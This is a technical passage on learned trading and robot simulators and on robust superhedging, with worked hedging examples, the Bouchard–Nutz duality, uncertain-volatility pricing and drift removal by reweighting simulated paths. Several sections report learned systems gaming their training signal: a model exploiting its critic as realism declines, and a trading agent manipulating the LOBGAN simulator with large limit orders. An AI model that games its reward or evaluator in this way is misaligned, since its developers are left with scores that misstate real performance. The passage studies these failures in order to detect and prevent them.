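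A simulator that predicts better can still produce worse policies. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) started from a published neural network that simulates a four-legged robot. Policies trained in it could walk in a separate physics simulation. Singh trained 18 copies of the network further on data from that physics simulation. All 18 predicted the robot's motion better than the original, both one step and eight steps ahead, yet 13 of them produced policies that failed. A developer who chose a simulator by its short-range accuracy could therefore easily have chosen one that produces worse policies, although the experiment does not show that the failed policies exploited their simulators.

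### Making order-flow simulators more realistic

Developers of order-flow simulators are working on a different weakness, errors that build up as a model continues from its own output. *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (Bismuth, Mohl and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 78.5-million-parameter model of trading in Alphabet's shares, the gap between simulated and real messages grew 3.1-fold over 500 messages.

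Their remedy adds a second stage of training, in which a separate network, the critic, learns to distinguish real sequences of 500 messages from simulated ones. Ordinary gradient methods cannot pass the critic's score back to the model, because the program that matches buy and sell orders lies between them. Bismuth and colleagues instead create 16 slightly altered versions of the model, let each continue the same 128 stretches of real history, and shift the model towards the versions whose output the critic is least able to distinguish from real data. A penalty keeps the model close to its original form, and the critic continues to learn throughout.

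On 28 later trading days, this reduced the average distance between simulated and real data by 17.6% across 21 market statistics, and the growth in error over 500 messages fell from 3.1-fold to 2.3-fold. Using the same amount of computation to continue the original training produced no measurable improvement.

The model also learned to exploit its critic. In three trial runs, realism improved for about 15 to 20 training steps and then declined, even as the model's score from the critic kept rising. By step 50, one version was 25% less realistic than the model before this stage. Bismuth and colleagues therefore used a benchmark that played no part in the training to decide when to stop.

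The simulation of the bid-ask spread got worse by 34%, probably because the critic receives the messages but not the resulting order book. That error matters for a market-making agent. Bismuth and colleagues did not train the model to respond realistically to an outside trader's orders, but they call such training the most consequential target for future work.

### Would the tests detect exploitation?

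Statistical comparisons with past data test a simulator's realism only when no agent is trading in it. When Kawawa-Beaudan and colleagues injected orders into TradeFM, they checked only the direction of the price move. *LOB-Impact Benchmark* (Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures the size and duration of the response. In real markets, the price impact of a large order grows roughly with the square root of its size, so doubling the order raises the impact by about 41%. After the order ends, the impact fades to about two-thirds of its peak and later to about half.

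Nigmatulin and colleagues fed a large order, split into 100 small market orders, into five neural simulators for each of five stocks. In all 25 combinations, price impact grew faster than the square-root law predicts, with exponents from 0.63 to 1.21 instead of 0.5. In none of them did the impact show a credible decline after the order ended. For shares of the chipmaker AMD, the impact was 4 to 17 times too strong by the benchmark's standard measure. The researchers warn that such a simulator can reward trading schedules that would do badly in a real market.

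Simulators that were more statistically realistic did not reliably respond more realistically to injected orders. The correlation between the simulators' rankings on the two measures was 0.54 for Alphabet and −0.71 for Microsoft. Simulated prices also drifted when no orders were injected, in one case falling by 251 ticks per run for AMD. An agent could profit from this drift by selling shares short.

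*Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026) describes one way to correct a simulator's response to trades. It adds a rule that makes simulated selling more likely after recent buying, with an effect that fades over time. The price then rises more and more slowly during a large purchase and partly falls back afterwards, as it does in real markets.

A simulator could show realistic impact on this benchmark and still be exploitable, because the benchmark uses a fixed schedule of market orders. LOBGAN responded plausibly to market orders, but an agent learned to manipulate it with large limit orders. A direct test would be to train an agent in the simulator and check its profits outside it. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) recommends testing learned simulators by training policies in them, because passive checks can miss errors that a policy would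 exploit.

In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) build such a test into the simulator's training. One player searches for the policy whose simulated value is furthest from its true value, and the other adjusts the simulator to shrink that gap. In control experiments, the method reduced prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the regions that mattered most to policies. It needs data from the real environment about the policies that expose the errors, and in a market, getting those data can mean placing the orders and taking the losses. The method looks for the worst policy for a given simulator, whereas superhedging looks for a strategy that holds up under the worst model.

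## What does robust superhedging guarantee, and how is the hedge computed?

Robust superhedging guarantees that the seller of a claim will not lose money in any outcome that is possible under at least one model in the chosen set. The seller fixes the starting capital and the trading rule in advance, without knowing which model is right. The seller finds the cheapest such hedge by solving a handful of inequalities when the market has a few possible prices, or a differential equation when only a range for the stock's volatility is known. An outcome that is impossible under every model in the set can still cause a loss.

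### One hedge for two models

In the earlier stock example, a share costs 100 and goes to 110 or 90. Suppose the seller of the call with strike 100 also allows for a large-move model, in which the share goes to 120 or 80. The set contains both models and every mixture of them, such as a market where a coin toss decides between small and large moves. The call pays 20 at 120, 10 at 110, and nothing at 90 or 80. The interest rate is zero.

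The seller starts with capital x and holds h shares. Capital plus trading gains must cover the payoff at each of the four prices:

x + 20h ≥ 20 (stock at 120)

x + 10h ≥ 10 (stock at 110)

x − 10h ≥ 0 (stock at 90)

x − 20h ≥ 0 (stock at 80)

Adding the conditions for 120 and 80 eliminates h and leaves 2x ≥ 20, so the seller needs at least 10. With exactly 10, the condition at 120 requires h ≥ ½ and the condition at 80 requires h ≤ ½, so the seller must hold half a share. This hedge satisfies the conditions at all four prices.

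| Stock price | Capital plus trading gain | Payoff owed | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 10 + 10 = 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 110 | 10 + 5 = 15 | 10 | 5 |
| 90 | 10 − 5 = 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 80 | 10 − 10 = 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robust superhedging price is therefore 10, twice the call's price under the small-move model.

The buyer's side gives a matching lower bound on the price. If the buyer pays y for the call and sells h shares short, the result is the payoff minus h(S − 100) minus y, where S is the final stock price. This is never negative only if y + 10h ≤ 10 (from S = 110) and y − 10h ≤ 0 (from S = 90). Adding these gives 2y ≤ 10, so the buyer can pay at most 5 without risking a loss. Selling half a share short achieves this bound, with a result of 0 after a small move and 5 after a large one. The seller has an arbitrage at a price of 10, and the buyer has one at 5. Strictly between those prices,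 neither side can rule out a loss.

These inequalities contain no probabilities, so models that allow the same outcomes with different odds give the same superhedging price. Adding a model to the set raises the price only if it adds outcomes, as the large-move model does here with 120 and 80.

The hedge's final value, 10 + ½(S − 100), is linear in the stock price S and is at least the call's payoff everywhere from 80 to 120. The seller is therefore also covered at prices such as 87 and 104, which no model in the set produces. At 130, however, the seller has 25 and owes 30.

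In this example, the robust price equals the higher of the two models' separate prices, but that isn't true in general. A claim that pays 1 at 120 or 90 and nothing at 110 or 80 costs ½ to hedge exactly under either model alone. The small-move hedge sells one twentieth of a share short, while the large-move hedge buys one fortieth. The seller must choose one position before the price moves, and neither of these covers the claim under both models. With initial capital x and h shares, covering the claim at 120 and 90 requires x + 20h ≥ 1 and x − 10h ≥ 1. Adding one third of the first condition to two thirds of the second gives x ≥ 1, so the seller needs the full payoff upfront, twice the price under either model alone.

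### The least capital is the highest expected payoff

The general definition has the same form. With Z for the payoff and δₖ for the shareholding, as before, the robust superhedging price π(Z) is the smallest starting capital x for which some strategy δ satisfies

x + Σₖ δₖ (Sₖ₊₁ − Sₖ) ≥ Z

with probability one under every model in the set. Mathematicians say that such an inequality holds quasi-surely. Nutz (2013), in *Superreplication under Model Uncertainty in Discrete Time*, stresses that the strategy must be one and the same for all the models.

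A second way to calculate the price uses martingale measures. Take all the martingale measures consistent with the model set, meaning those that give zero probability to any event that is impossible under every model. The duality theorem equates the least capital with the highest expected payoff over these measures:

π(Z) = sup E_Q[Z], over all consistent martingale measures Q

Here sup denotes the least upper bound. We can check the formula for the call. Under a martingale measure, the stock's expected gains and losses balance, so the call's expected payoff is half the expected size of the stock's move. The move is between 10 and 20, so the expected payoff is between 5 and 10. It equals 10 under the measure that gives 120 and 80 equal chances.

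The claim that pays at 120 or 90 shows why the set must include mixtures. Under a law that gives 120 a probability of one third and 90 a probability of two thirds, the expected stock price is 100 and the claim is certain to pay 1. Neither original model allows both prices. If every martingale measure had to be consistent with one of the two original models, the highest expected payoff would be only ½ and the formula would fail.

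One half of the duality has a short proof. If capital x and strategy δ cover the claim Z, then x plus the trading gains is at least Z, and the same inequality holds for expected values under any consistent martingale measure Q. Each trading gain δₖ(Sₖ₊₁ − Sₖ) has an expected value of zero under Q because the seller chooses the holding before the price moves, so x ≥ E_Q[Z]. (In infinite markets, the proof also has to ensure that these expected values exist.) We can therefore show that a given capital is too low by finding one consistent martingale measure under which the claim's expected value is higher, and show that it is enough by finding one strategy that covers the claim.

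The hard half of the proof is showing that there is no gap between the two. With one stock, one trading period and finitely many prices, a graph of the payoff at each possible stock price is enough to show this. A superhedge is a straight line on or above all the points, and its cost is the line's height at today's price. The line with the lowest cost must touch a point on each side of today's price, or one exactly at it, since a line that touched points on only one side could be tilted to reduce its cost. We can then assign probabilities to the prices where the line touches points, so that their average is today's price. Because the line is straight, its average height under this law equals its height at today's price, which is the capital. Because the line touches the points at those prices, its average height is also the expected payoff.

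With infinitely many outcomes, the line may come ever closer to the payoffs without touching any, so there may be no worst martingale measure, only a sequence of ever worse ones. The usual proof for a single model starts with the set of all claims that a seller can cover with no capital. If a claim lies outside this set, the Hahn–Banach theorem gives a linear pricing rule that separates the claim from the set. This works only if the set is closed, meaning that a limit of coverable claims is itself coverable.

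Nutz proved a version of this closedness for a set of models and one stock. The proof uses medial limits, which are generalised limits that exist only under an extra axiom of set theory, such as the continuum hypothesis. It showed that a cheapest strategy exists, but left open whether the worst pricing rule always comes from probability laws.

### The Bouchard–Nutz theorem

*Arbitrage and Duality in Nondominated Discrete-Time Models* (Bouchard and Nutz, 2015) settled that question for markets with finitely many trading dates. In its setting, each date and price history has its own set of laws for the next move. Each set is convex, meaning that it contains all mixtures of its members. A complete model picks one law from the relevant set at every date and history. The market can include several stocks, which the seller trades at every date, and a finite number of options, which the seller can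 trade only at the start.

Their no-arbitrage condition applies to the set of models as a whole. It rules out any strategy that never loses under any of the models and has a positive chance of gaining under at least one. If every model is free of arbitrage, so is the set, but the set can be free of arbitrage even if some of its models are not. Suppose the four-price market also includes a model in which the stock rises to 110 for certain. A trading agent trained only in a simulator of that model would find a riskless profit by buying shares. Under other models in the set, the same purchase can lose 10 or 20, so the false arbitrage disappears when the whole set is considered.

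Bouchard and Nutz prove that the condition holds exactly when, for every model in the set, some consistent martingale measure gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the model. Under this condition, the duality formula holds for a very wide class of claims, and some strategy superhedges the claim from the least possible starting capital whenever that capital is finite. The arbitrage-free prices of a claim form the open interval between the buyer's and the seller's bounds, unless the bounds coincide, in which case the claim has an exact hedge and a single price.

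Because the set has this step-by-step structure, the seller can compute the price by working backwards from the last date. Suppose the stock in the four-price example moves a second time, again by 10 or 20 in either direction. A call spread pays nothing if the final price S is below 100, S − 100 if it is between 100 and 120, and 20 if it is above 120. The seller first calculates the capital needed at each price the stock might reach after one move.

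| Price after the first move | Capital needed then | Worst law for the second move |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 15 | Up 10 or down 10, equally likely |
| 110 | 13.33 | Up 10 (probability ⅔) or down 20 (⅓) |
| 90 | 5 | Up 20 or down 20, equally likely |
| 80 | 0 | Any, since the spread cannot pay |

These amounts then serve as the payoffs for the first move. The worst-case law for that move gives 110 and 90 equal chances, so today's price is (13.33 + 5)/2, or about 9.17. If the stock had to make small moves at both dates, or large moves at both, the spread would cost exactly 5. The robust price is higher because the set includes markets whose behaviour changes with the price history. In reinforcement learning, this structure is called rectangularity.

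### Why unknown volatility needed new mathematics

The classical theory for a single model is enough for the four-price market, without the new theorem. An equal mixture of the two models gives every possible price a positive probability, so it can serve as a reference law. The same method works for any countable list of models.

It fails when the unknown is a number such as volatility, which measures how strongly the price fluctuates. If the volatility is constant, an observer who watches the price continuously can calculate it exactly from the sizes of the fluctuations, so the paths that a 20% model produces have probability zero in a 21% model. A single law can give positive probability to only countably many events that exclude one another, and there are uncountably many volatilities between 20% and 21%, so no reference law covers them all. Mathematicians call such a set of models nondominated,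 and Klein and Köstenberger (2026), in *Can the $L^1$-$L^\infty$ duality be restored...?*, give the Black-Scholes model with an unknown constant volatility and drift as an example.

Without a reference law, the seller cannot simply combine a good strategy from each model. Each strategy may fail on an event that has probability zero in its own model. A countable union of such events still has probability zero, but an uncountable union may have positive probability or no assigned probability at all. Bouchard and Nutz list several standard tools that fail in this setting, including the dominated convergence theorem, which is used to exchange limits and expected values. Klein and Köstenberger restore another, the duality between bounded claims and the laws that price them, for a broad class of nondominated sets by enlarging the collection of events to which the models assign probabilities.

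Bouchard and Nutz do without the missing tools by solving one trading period at a time. Within a period, a strategy is a list of numbers, one per stock, so the separation argument takes place in ordinary finite-dimensional space. It produces laws under which the stocks' expected gains are almost zero and the claim's expected payoff is almost π(Z). Because there is no arbitrage, other laws give small expected gains in any direction the stocks can move. Mixing in a little of these laws makes the expected gains exactly zero and changes the expected payoff by an amount that shrinks with the correction. The rest of the proof joins the periods, which requires a technical condition on how the set of laws varies with the price history.

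### Listing paths instead of laws

A seller can also drop probabilities and list the price paths on which the hedge must work. This is the pathwise approach, and the list is called a prediction set. *On robust fundamental theorems of asset pricing in discrete time* (2020) notes that the pathwise approach is the special case of the quasi-sure approach in which the model set contains every probability law. Each path then has probability one under some law, so the hedge must work on every path.

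Obłój and Wiesel (2018), in *A unified Framework for Robust Modelling of Financial Markets in discrete time*, prove a more general equivalence. Under mild technical conditions, every suitable set of models has a corresponding set of paths that gives the same pricing results, and vice versa. They also show that the robust price equals the ordinary superhedging price under one particular law, but this law depends on the claim, so a seller cannot choose one pessimistic model in advance and use it to price every claim.

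A hedge that must cover every path can cost more than the claim's highest expected payoff under the martingale measures that match market prices. *Model-Free Superhedging Duality* (Burzoni, Frittelli and Maggis, 2017) gives an example, simplified here. A stock costs 1 today and can end at any price from zero upwards. A traded option has a price of zero and pays off only if the stock ends strictly between 2 and 4. Any martingale measure that matches the option's price must give that range a probability of zero. A claim that pays 1 if the stock ends strictly inside the range therefore has a highest expected payoff of zero, but the cheapest hedge that covers every path costs ½, the price of half a share. The free option doesn't help, because its payoff shrinks to zero near the edges of the range while the claim still pays 1.

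Burzoni and colleagues restore the duality by requiring the hedge to work only on paths that have positive probability under some consistent martingale measure. The claim then costs nothing to hedge, but the seller relies entirely on the stock not ending between 2 and 4, as option prices imply.

### How traded options narrow the bounds

When other options trade, their prices rule out some of the martingale measures, and the seller can use the options in the hedge. Suppose that in the one-period market with four prices, a call with strike 110 trades at 2. It pays 10 at 120 and nothing elsewhere, so every martingale measure consistent with that price assigns probability 0.2 to the price 120. The expected payoff of the call with strike 100 then ranges from 6 to 8, instead of from 5 to 10.

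Starting with 8, the new upper bound, the seller can hedge by holding one third of a share and buying two thirds of the traded call. The hedge is worth 20 if the stock ends at 120, 10 at 110 and 0 at 80, which matches the payoff. At 90 the seller has 3.33 left over. The traded call covers part of the large payoff at 120, so the seller needs fewer shares and loses less when the stock falls.

Bouchard and Nutz express the general case as two nested problems. For a given portfolio of traded options, the worst martingale measure determines the capital needed for whatever the options leave uncovered. The seller then looks for the portfolio that minimizes the total cost. Allowing options in the hedge never raises the price, because the seller can choose to hold none.

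### Volatility known only to lie in a band

The best-known use of robust superhedging assumes that the stock's volatility σ stays between two limits, σ_min and σ_max, but may vary freely between them. Avellaneda, Levy and Paras (*Pricing and Hedging Derivative Securities in Markets with Uncertain Volatility*, 1995) suggest taking the limits from extreme values in option prices or in the historical record. Lyons (*Uncertain volatility and the risk-free synthesis of derivatives*, 1995) found riskless strategies for markets with several stocks, where a region of possible volatilities, which may depend on time and prices, replaces the two limits.

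The pricing equation follows from a comparison over a very short time dt. Let V(t, S) be the capital the seller needs at time t when the stock price is S, and suppose that prices move continuously and trading is free. The seller holds ∂V/∂S shares, so a price change dS adds (∂V/∂S) dS to the portfolio. Meanwhile, the capital needed changes by

(∂V/∂t) dt + (∂V/∂S) dS + ½ σ² S² (∂²V/∂S²) dt

The last term appears because the squared price change over a short time is σ²S² dt. The terms in dS cancel. The portfolio keeps up with the requirement if the remaining terms add up to zero or less for every volatility in the band, and the least capital makes the sum exactly zero in the worst case:

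∂V/∂t + ½ S² max(σ² ∂²V/∂S²) = 0

with the maximum taken over σ between σ_min and σ_max, and V equal to the payoff at expiry. This is the Black–Scholes–Barenblatt equation. The second derivative, which traders call gamma, measures how the value curves. Where the value is convex (gamma is positive), price swings cost the seller money and the maximum selects σ_max. Where it is concave, the seller's danger is a calm market and the maximum selects σ_min. If the two limits are equal, the equation reduces to the ordinary Black-Scholes equation.

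The stock's drift drops out along with dS. Xu (2014), in *Robust Valuation and Risk Measurement under Model Uncertainty*, found that the worst-case price stays the same even when the drift is also uncertain. This is useful for a trading agent because an error in a simulator's drift changes neither the capital nor the hedge.

A call's value is convex in the stock price, so the maximum is always reached at σ_max and the robust price is the Black-Scholes price at the top of the band. For a one-year call with strike 100 on a stock at 100, with a zero interest rate and a volatility band from 10% to 30%, the seller's price is 11.92, the Black-Scholes value at 30%. The buyer's bound is 3.99, the value at 10%.

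For a claim that is convex in some places and concave in others, no single volatility gives the robust price. Take the call spread again, now over one year, with the seller having sold the call with strike 100 and bought the one with strike 120. For any constant volatility in the band, the spread is worth at most about 6.5. The robust price is higher because, in the worst market, the stock is more volatile near 100, where the spread's value is convex, and less volatile near 120, where it is concave. But the robust price is at most about 11.8, the cost of pricing the two calls separately, with 30% volatility for the call sold and 10% for the call bought. Combining positions cannot raise the total, since hedges for the parts add up to a hedge for the whole. Avellaneda and colleagues see this as a way to capture the benefit of diversification.

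A computer can solve the equation backwards on a tree of prices. In a simplified tree, the price rises by a fixed step, stays put or falls by the same step, and each of the two moves has probability p. The value at a point is then

V = V_stay + p (V_up + V_down − 2V_stay)

where the three values on the right come from the next date. The bracket is positive where the value is convex, and the program then uses the largest p that the band allows. Where the bracket is negative, it uses the smallest. The hedge is the difference between V_up and V_down divided by the difference between the two stock prices, just as in the two-outcome example. Avellaneda, Levy and Paras (1994), in an unpublished case study with the same main title, constructed trees of this kind whose volatility stays within the band as the time between trades shrinks to zero.

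On a tree with large time steps, the result isn't a true superhedge if σ_min is above zero, because the computed capital may not cover a path on which the price never moves. Such paths are possible, however unlikely, and become negligible only as the time steps shrink.

Most payoffs also have kinks, and the resulting value may lack the second derivative that the argument above assumes. Gozzi and Vargiolu (2002), in *Superreplication of European multiasset derivatives with bounded stochastic volatility*, proved under convexity assumptions that the equation still yields a superhedge.

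*Managing the Volatility Risk of Portfolios of Derivative Securities* (Avellaneda and Paras, 1996) also uses traded options, adding a search over option portfolios so that the equation has to price only the remaining risk. In *Robust option pricing*, El Jerrari ran numerical tests in which the price range narrowed as the number of hedging options increased.

### Hedging with the wrong volatility

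Many sellers simply assume one volatility, σ̂, and use the Black-Scholes hedge. The same short-time comparison gives the exact cost of being wrong. If the seller charges the Black-Scholes price at σ̂ and the true volatility at time t is σₜ, the portfolio gains on the option's computed value at the rate ½(σ̂² − σₜ²)S²Γ, where Γ is the computed gamma. At expiry the computed value equals the payoff, so the final profit or loss is

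PL = ½ ∫ (σ̂² − σₜ²) Sₜ² Γₜ dt

over the life of the option. If gamma is never negative and the assumed volatility is never below the true one, no part of this integral can be negative. The seller then makes a profit or breaks even on every path. El Karoui, Jeanblanc-Picquè and Shreve (1998), in *Robustness of the Black and Scholes Formula*, proved this one-sided guarantee for a true volatility that is unknown and random.

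For the one-year call, a seller who assumes 30% volatility when the true volatility is 20% earns about 0.013 on the first trading day. If the stock has no drift, the average profit over the whole year is 3.96, the difference between the Black-Scholes values at the two volatilities. The profit varies with the path because gamma is large when the stock is near the strike and small when it is far away. A seller who assumes 20% when the true volatility is 30% loses money on every path, 3.96 on average.

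Overestimating volatility is therefore safe for calls, puts and other European claims (those whose payoff depends only on the price at expiry) with a convex payoff. *Robustness of delta hedging for pathdependent options in local volatility models* notes that convexity is enough to guarantee this in any reasonable model in which volatility depends on time and the stock price. For the call spread, overestimating can cause a loss. If the stock climbs to 120 and stays near there, the spread's gamma is negative, so volatility below the seller's assumption makes the integral negative. The Black–Scholes–Barenblatt hedge avoids this by switching its assumed volatility whenever gamma changes sign, which keeps every part of the integral at zero or above.

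A sudden jump in the price breaks the guarantee even for a call, because the formula assumes that the seller can adjust the hedge continuously. Suppose the seller assumes 30% volatility and the stock drops from 100 to 80 just after the sale. The hedge of 0.56 shares loses 11.19, which leaves 0.73 of the original 11.92. At the new price and the same volatility, the call is worth 3.53, so the seller is 2.80 short.

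To cover jumps, the seller must include models with jumps in the set. Nutz (2014), in *Robust Superhedging with Jumps and Diffusion*, proved the duality and the existence of a cheapest strategy for many such sets in continuous time, provided that the price also keeps fluctuating between jumps. *Robust Hedging of American Options via Aggregated Snell Envelopes* (2025) extends such results to American options, which the owner can exercise at any time before expiry. *Robust Pricing and Hedging of American Options in Continuous Time* (2025) instead treats the American option as a European one in an enlarged space of outcomes.

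## Can false profits be removed from the simulator before training?

A developer can remove the false profits that come from errors in a simulator's average returns. A method from 2021 first trains an agent that has nothing to hedge, so that it learns only how to profit from the simulator. The developer then changes the probabilities of the simulated paths until no strategy has a positive expected profit, and trains the hedging agent under the new probabilities. The method also removes real profits, and it can leave other errors in place, including wrong volatility and wrong reactions to the agent's own orders.

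### Finding the simulator's statistical arbitrage

The method comes from the 2021 paper in which Buehler and colleagues warned about the drift in S&P 500 data. Take again the stock that costs 100 and goes to 110 or 90, with no interest or trading costs, and suppose the simulator puts the chance of a rise at 0.6. An agent that owes nothing buys a shares, so it gains 10a if the stock rises and loses 10a if it falls. With exponential utility and a risk aversion λ of 0.1, its best holding minimises the expected value of exp(−λG), where G is the trading gain. Here that expected value is

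0.6 exp(−a) + 0.4 exp(a)

The minimum is where exp(2a) = 1.5, so the agent buys about 0.20 shares. This position earns 0.41 on average in the simulator.

Buehler and colleagues then give each simulated path the weight

w = exp(−λG\*) / E[exp(−λG\*)]

where G\* is this agent's gain on the path. The more the agent earned on a path, the lower the path's weight. In the example, the weights are 0.83 for a rise and 1.25 for a fall. Multiplying the simulator's probabilities by these weights gives each outcome a probability of 0.5, so a share no longer has an expected gain.

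The weights work because the agent has already found the best strategy. Suppose it adds a small amount ε of some other strategy, whose own gain is B. Neither a small positive amount nor a small negative one can improve on the best strategy, so the derivative of E[exp(−λ(G\* + εB))] with respect to ε must be zero at ε = 0. This first-order condition says that

E[exp(−λG\*) B] = 0

Dividing by E[exp(−λG\*)] turns the left side into the expected value of B under the reweighted probabilities. Every strategy therefore has an expected gain of zero, including one that buys a share only on a certain date after a certain price history. The weights are positive and average one, so they define a probability law, and that law is a martingale measure.

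When there are many martingale measures, this method selects the one closest to the simulator's law in relative entropy. Relative entropy is the expected value of log w under the new law. It is zero if the two laws are identical and about 0.02 in the example.

### Separating the hedge from the bet

Suppose the agent has sold the call with strike 100. The exact hedge is 0.50 shares, but the agent buys 0.70 if it was trained in the original simulator. The extra 0.20 shares are the same bet it makes when it owes nothing. If it was trained on the reweighted outcomes, it buys exactly 0.50.

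The same split holds for any claim. Let Z be the payoff owed, and write the agent's total trading gain as G\* + H. Then

E[exp(−λ(G\* + H − Z))] = E[exp(−λG\*)] × E_Q[exp(−λ(H − Z))]

where E_Q is the expected value under the reweighted law. The first factor on the right does not depend on H, so the agent does best when H is the gain from the best hedge under the reweighted law. Its full position is the sum of that hedge and a bet, and the bet is the same whatever claim it has sold. The proof requires exponential utility and free trading. Under those conditions, as Buehler and colleagues note in a companion paper, a developer could also train both agents in the original simulator and subtract the bet from the hedging agent's positions.

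A less cautious agent, with λ at 0.01 instead of 0.1, adds 2.03 shares to the half share it needs, so most of its position is speculation. The weights stay the same because the larger gains exactly offset the smaller λ. If the true chance of a rise is 0.45, the half share still hedges the call exactly, but each extra share loses 1 on average. The cautious agent then loses an average of 0.20 on its bet, and the less cautious agent loses 2.03.

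### Allowing for trading costs

A small drift does no harm if exploiting it costs more than it earns. Buehler and colleagues therefore subtract trading costs from the first agent's gains. Suppose buying or selling a share in the example costs 1. The agent then gains 9 per share if the stock rises and loses 11 if it falls, so it buys only 0.10 shares. The weights become 0.917 and 1.125, which lowers the chance of a rise from 0.6 to 0.55. The expected gain on a share, before costs, is then 1, which equals the cost of buying it. If the cost were 2 or more, the agent would not trade and the probabilities would not change.

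Buehler and colleagues call the resulting law a near-martingale measure. For each instrument with current price S and final value S_T, it satisfies

S − c_sell ≤ E_Q[S_T] ≤ S + c_buy

where c_sell and c_buy are the costs of selling and buying a small amount, and the expected value uses everything known at the time of the trade. They prove that this condition holds exactly when no strategy has a positive expected profit after costs.

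The remaining drift can distort a hedge. The seller of a put with strike 100 hedges by selling shares short. At a cost of 1 per share, the agent in the example would sell 0.40 shares if the stock had no drift, but it sells only 0.30 under the near-martingale measure, because each share sold short also loses 1 on average. To avoid this, a developer can compute the weights as if trading were free and include the costs only when training the hedge.

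### Tests in two market simulators

Buehler and colleagues first tried the method on a vector autoregression fitted to the EURO STOXX 50, an index of large eurozone companies. They generated 100,000 paths of 30 days, each with prices for the index and a grid of calls and puts, and set trading costs at 0.1%. After reweighting, the average gain on the options fell to within the trading cost. They then trained a new agent to look for profit on the reweighted paths with trading costs of 0.2%, and its gains clustered tightly around zero.

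The first agent is a neural network, so it may not find the best strategy. The companion paper proves a limit on the false profit that can remain as a result. If the agent's expected value of exp(−λG) is at most 1 + ε times the lowest possible value, no strategy under the new weights is worth more than log(1 + ε)/λ in cash to an agent with exponential utility and risk aversion λ. For an ε of 1% and a λ of 0.1, that is about 0.10. The limit grows without bound as λ falls towards zero, so it does not cap the plain expected profit.

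The second simulator was a generative adversarial network. The agents had sold a digital call, which pays a fixed sum if the index ends above the strike, and hedged it by trading the index and two other calls. Buehler and colleagues evaluated both hedges in the original simulator. The agent trained on reweighted paths had fewer extreme results than the one trained on the original paths. When the researchers subtracted the profit-seeking positions from the trades of the agent trained on the original paths, the two distributions of profit and loss almost coincided, as the split predicts.

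They also tested the agents in markets that differ from the simulator. They changed the path probabilities by a relative entropy of 0.05 and then 0.5, in ways that would hurt an agent relying on the simulated drift. In the two-outcome example, a relative entropy of 0.05 would lower the chance of a rise from 0.6 to about 0.44, and 0.5 would lower it to about 0.12. Even a relatively small change made the original agent's results much worse, while the drift-free agent's results hardly changed.

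This result supports the claim that the method protects against errors in drift, but the test favoured the drift-free agent. Buehler and colleagues chose changes that targeted the other agent's weakness and did not search for the changes that would most hurt the drift-free hedge. They also used simulated paths, not market data.

### Errors that reweighting leaves in place

Reweighting changes how often the simulated paths occur, but it cannot add new ones. If the simulator produces only the prices 110 and 90 while the real stock can also fall to 80, no reweighting will make it produce 80. A seller who received 5 for the call and bought half a share would lose 5 if the stock fell to 80.

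Even among the paths that the simulator produces, the agent trains under only one martingale measure, whereas superhedging considers the worst case over all of them. Suppose the simulator gives the prices 110, 100 and 90 probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Drift removal changes these to about 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35, so the expected payoff of the call becomes 3.49, while its superhedging price is 5. The reweighted law has no drift, but it still relies on the simulator's estimate of how often the stock price stays unchanged.

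Buehler and colleagues show that, in continuous time, reweighting removes the drift but leaves volatility unchanged. The simulator assigns zero probability to paths with a different volatility, so reweighting cannot add them. An agent that learns the Black-Scholes hedge from drift-free paths whose volatility is too low, and charges the corresponding price, will still lose money on the calls it sells.

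When trading happens only at discrete dates, reweighting the simulated paths can change volatility. The companion paper simulates a stock with 15% volatility whose options trade at prices that imply 20%, so an agent can profit by selling options and hedging them. Drift removal gives more weight to turbulent paths, which brings the simulated volatility into line with option prices. The reweighted simulator may be less accurate than the original, because option sellers in real markets may earn a lasting premium for the risk they take.

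The method fails if the simulator contains a true arbitrage. An agent could then keep enlarging a riskless trade, so there would be no best strategy from which to calculate weights. Simulated option prices can easily contain static arbitrage, a riskless profit from prices that are inconsistent with one another on a single date. For example, a call might cost less than another with the same strike and an earlier expiry. Buehler, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *DYSANOS*, warn that a learning agent can exploit such prices. Their simulator, like the two from 2021, represents option prices in a form that rules out static arbitrage.

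The method also requires that prices not depend on the agent's trades. The first-order condition assumes that adding a strategy with gain B adds B to the total, which is false if the new trades change later prices. A reactive simulator might have no drift when nobody trades, so that every weight equals one, yet an agent could still push up the price of shares it holds and sell them at a profit. The agent in LOBGAN, the simulated stock exchange, learned to move prices in this way. The method allows for costs that rise with the size of a trade, but not for lasting effects on the market, so it offers no protection in the clearest known case of simulator exploitation in trading.

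### The real profits that disappear

If the chance of a rise really is 0.6, the drift-free agent gives up a real average profit of 0.41. Buehler and colleagues accept this loss in the companion paper. They agree that some historical gains, such as those from selling puts, make economic sense as a reward for risk. But they object that an agent trained on those gains relies too heavily on their estimated size and persistence. They compare drift removal to the standard practice of managing a stock portfolio with a risk model that doesn't forecast average returns.

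Simple arithmetic supports their caution. If annual returns are independent with a standard deviation of 20%, ten years of data give an average return with a standard error of 6.3 percentage points, which is as large as many of the average returns a developer would want to estimate. If daily returns are normally distributed, the same ten years give an estimate of volatility with a standard error of about 0.3 points.

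In *Rethinking Synthetic Scenario Realism*, Hashimoto, Ozaki and colleagues (2026) prove that an unrealistic simulator can still train a good hedge. The extra risk from training in a simulator is at most the learning error plus twice the largest difference between real and simulated risk over all permitted strategies. A drift-free simulator can therefore be good enough if the agent is limited to modest positions. If the agent can hold thousands of shares, even a small real drift makes the gap between real and simulated risk large and the guarantee weak.

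Removing drift suits an agent meant to hedge, but an agent meant to find profitable trades would then learn only to stay out of the market.

### Choosing a stricter risk measure instead

A developer can also discourage speculation by changing what the agent minimises. François, Gauthier and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Difference between Deep Hedging and Delta Hedging a Statistical Arbitrage?*, trained agents to hedge a 63-day call costing 3.16 in a market model fitted to S&P 500 returns from 2016 to 2020. Each agent minimised CVaR over a different worst fraction of outcomes. The researchers then subtracted the ordinary delta hedge from each agent's positions and measured the profit on what was left.

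| Worst fraction of outcomes in CVaR | Average profit on the difference | Rank correlation with the delta hedge |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.37 | −0.27 |
| 50% | 1.37 | −0.27 |
| 15% | −0.04 | 0.94 |
| 5% | −0.37 | 0.97 |

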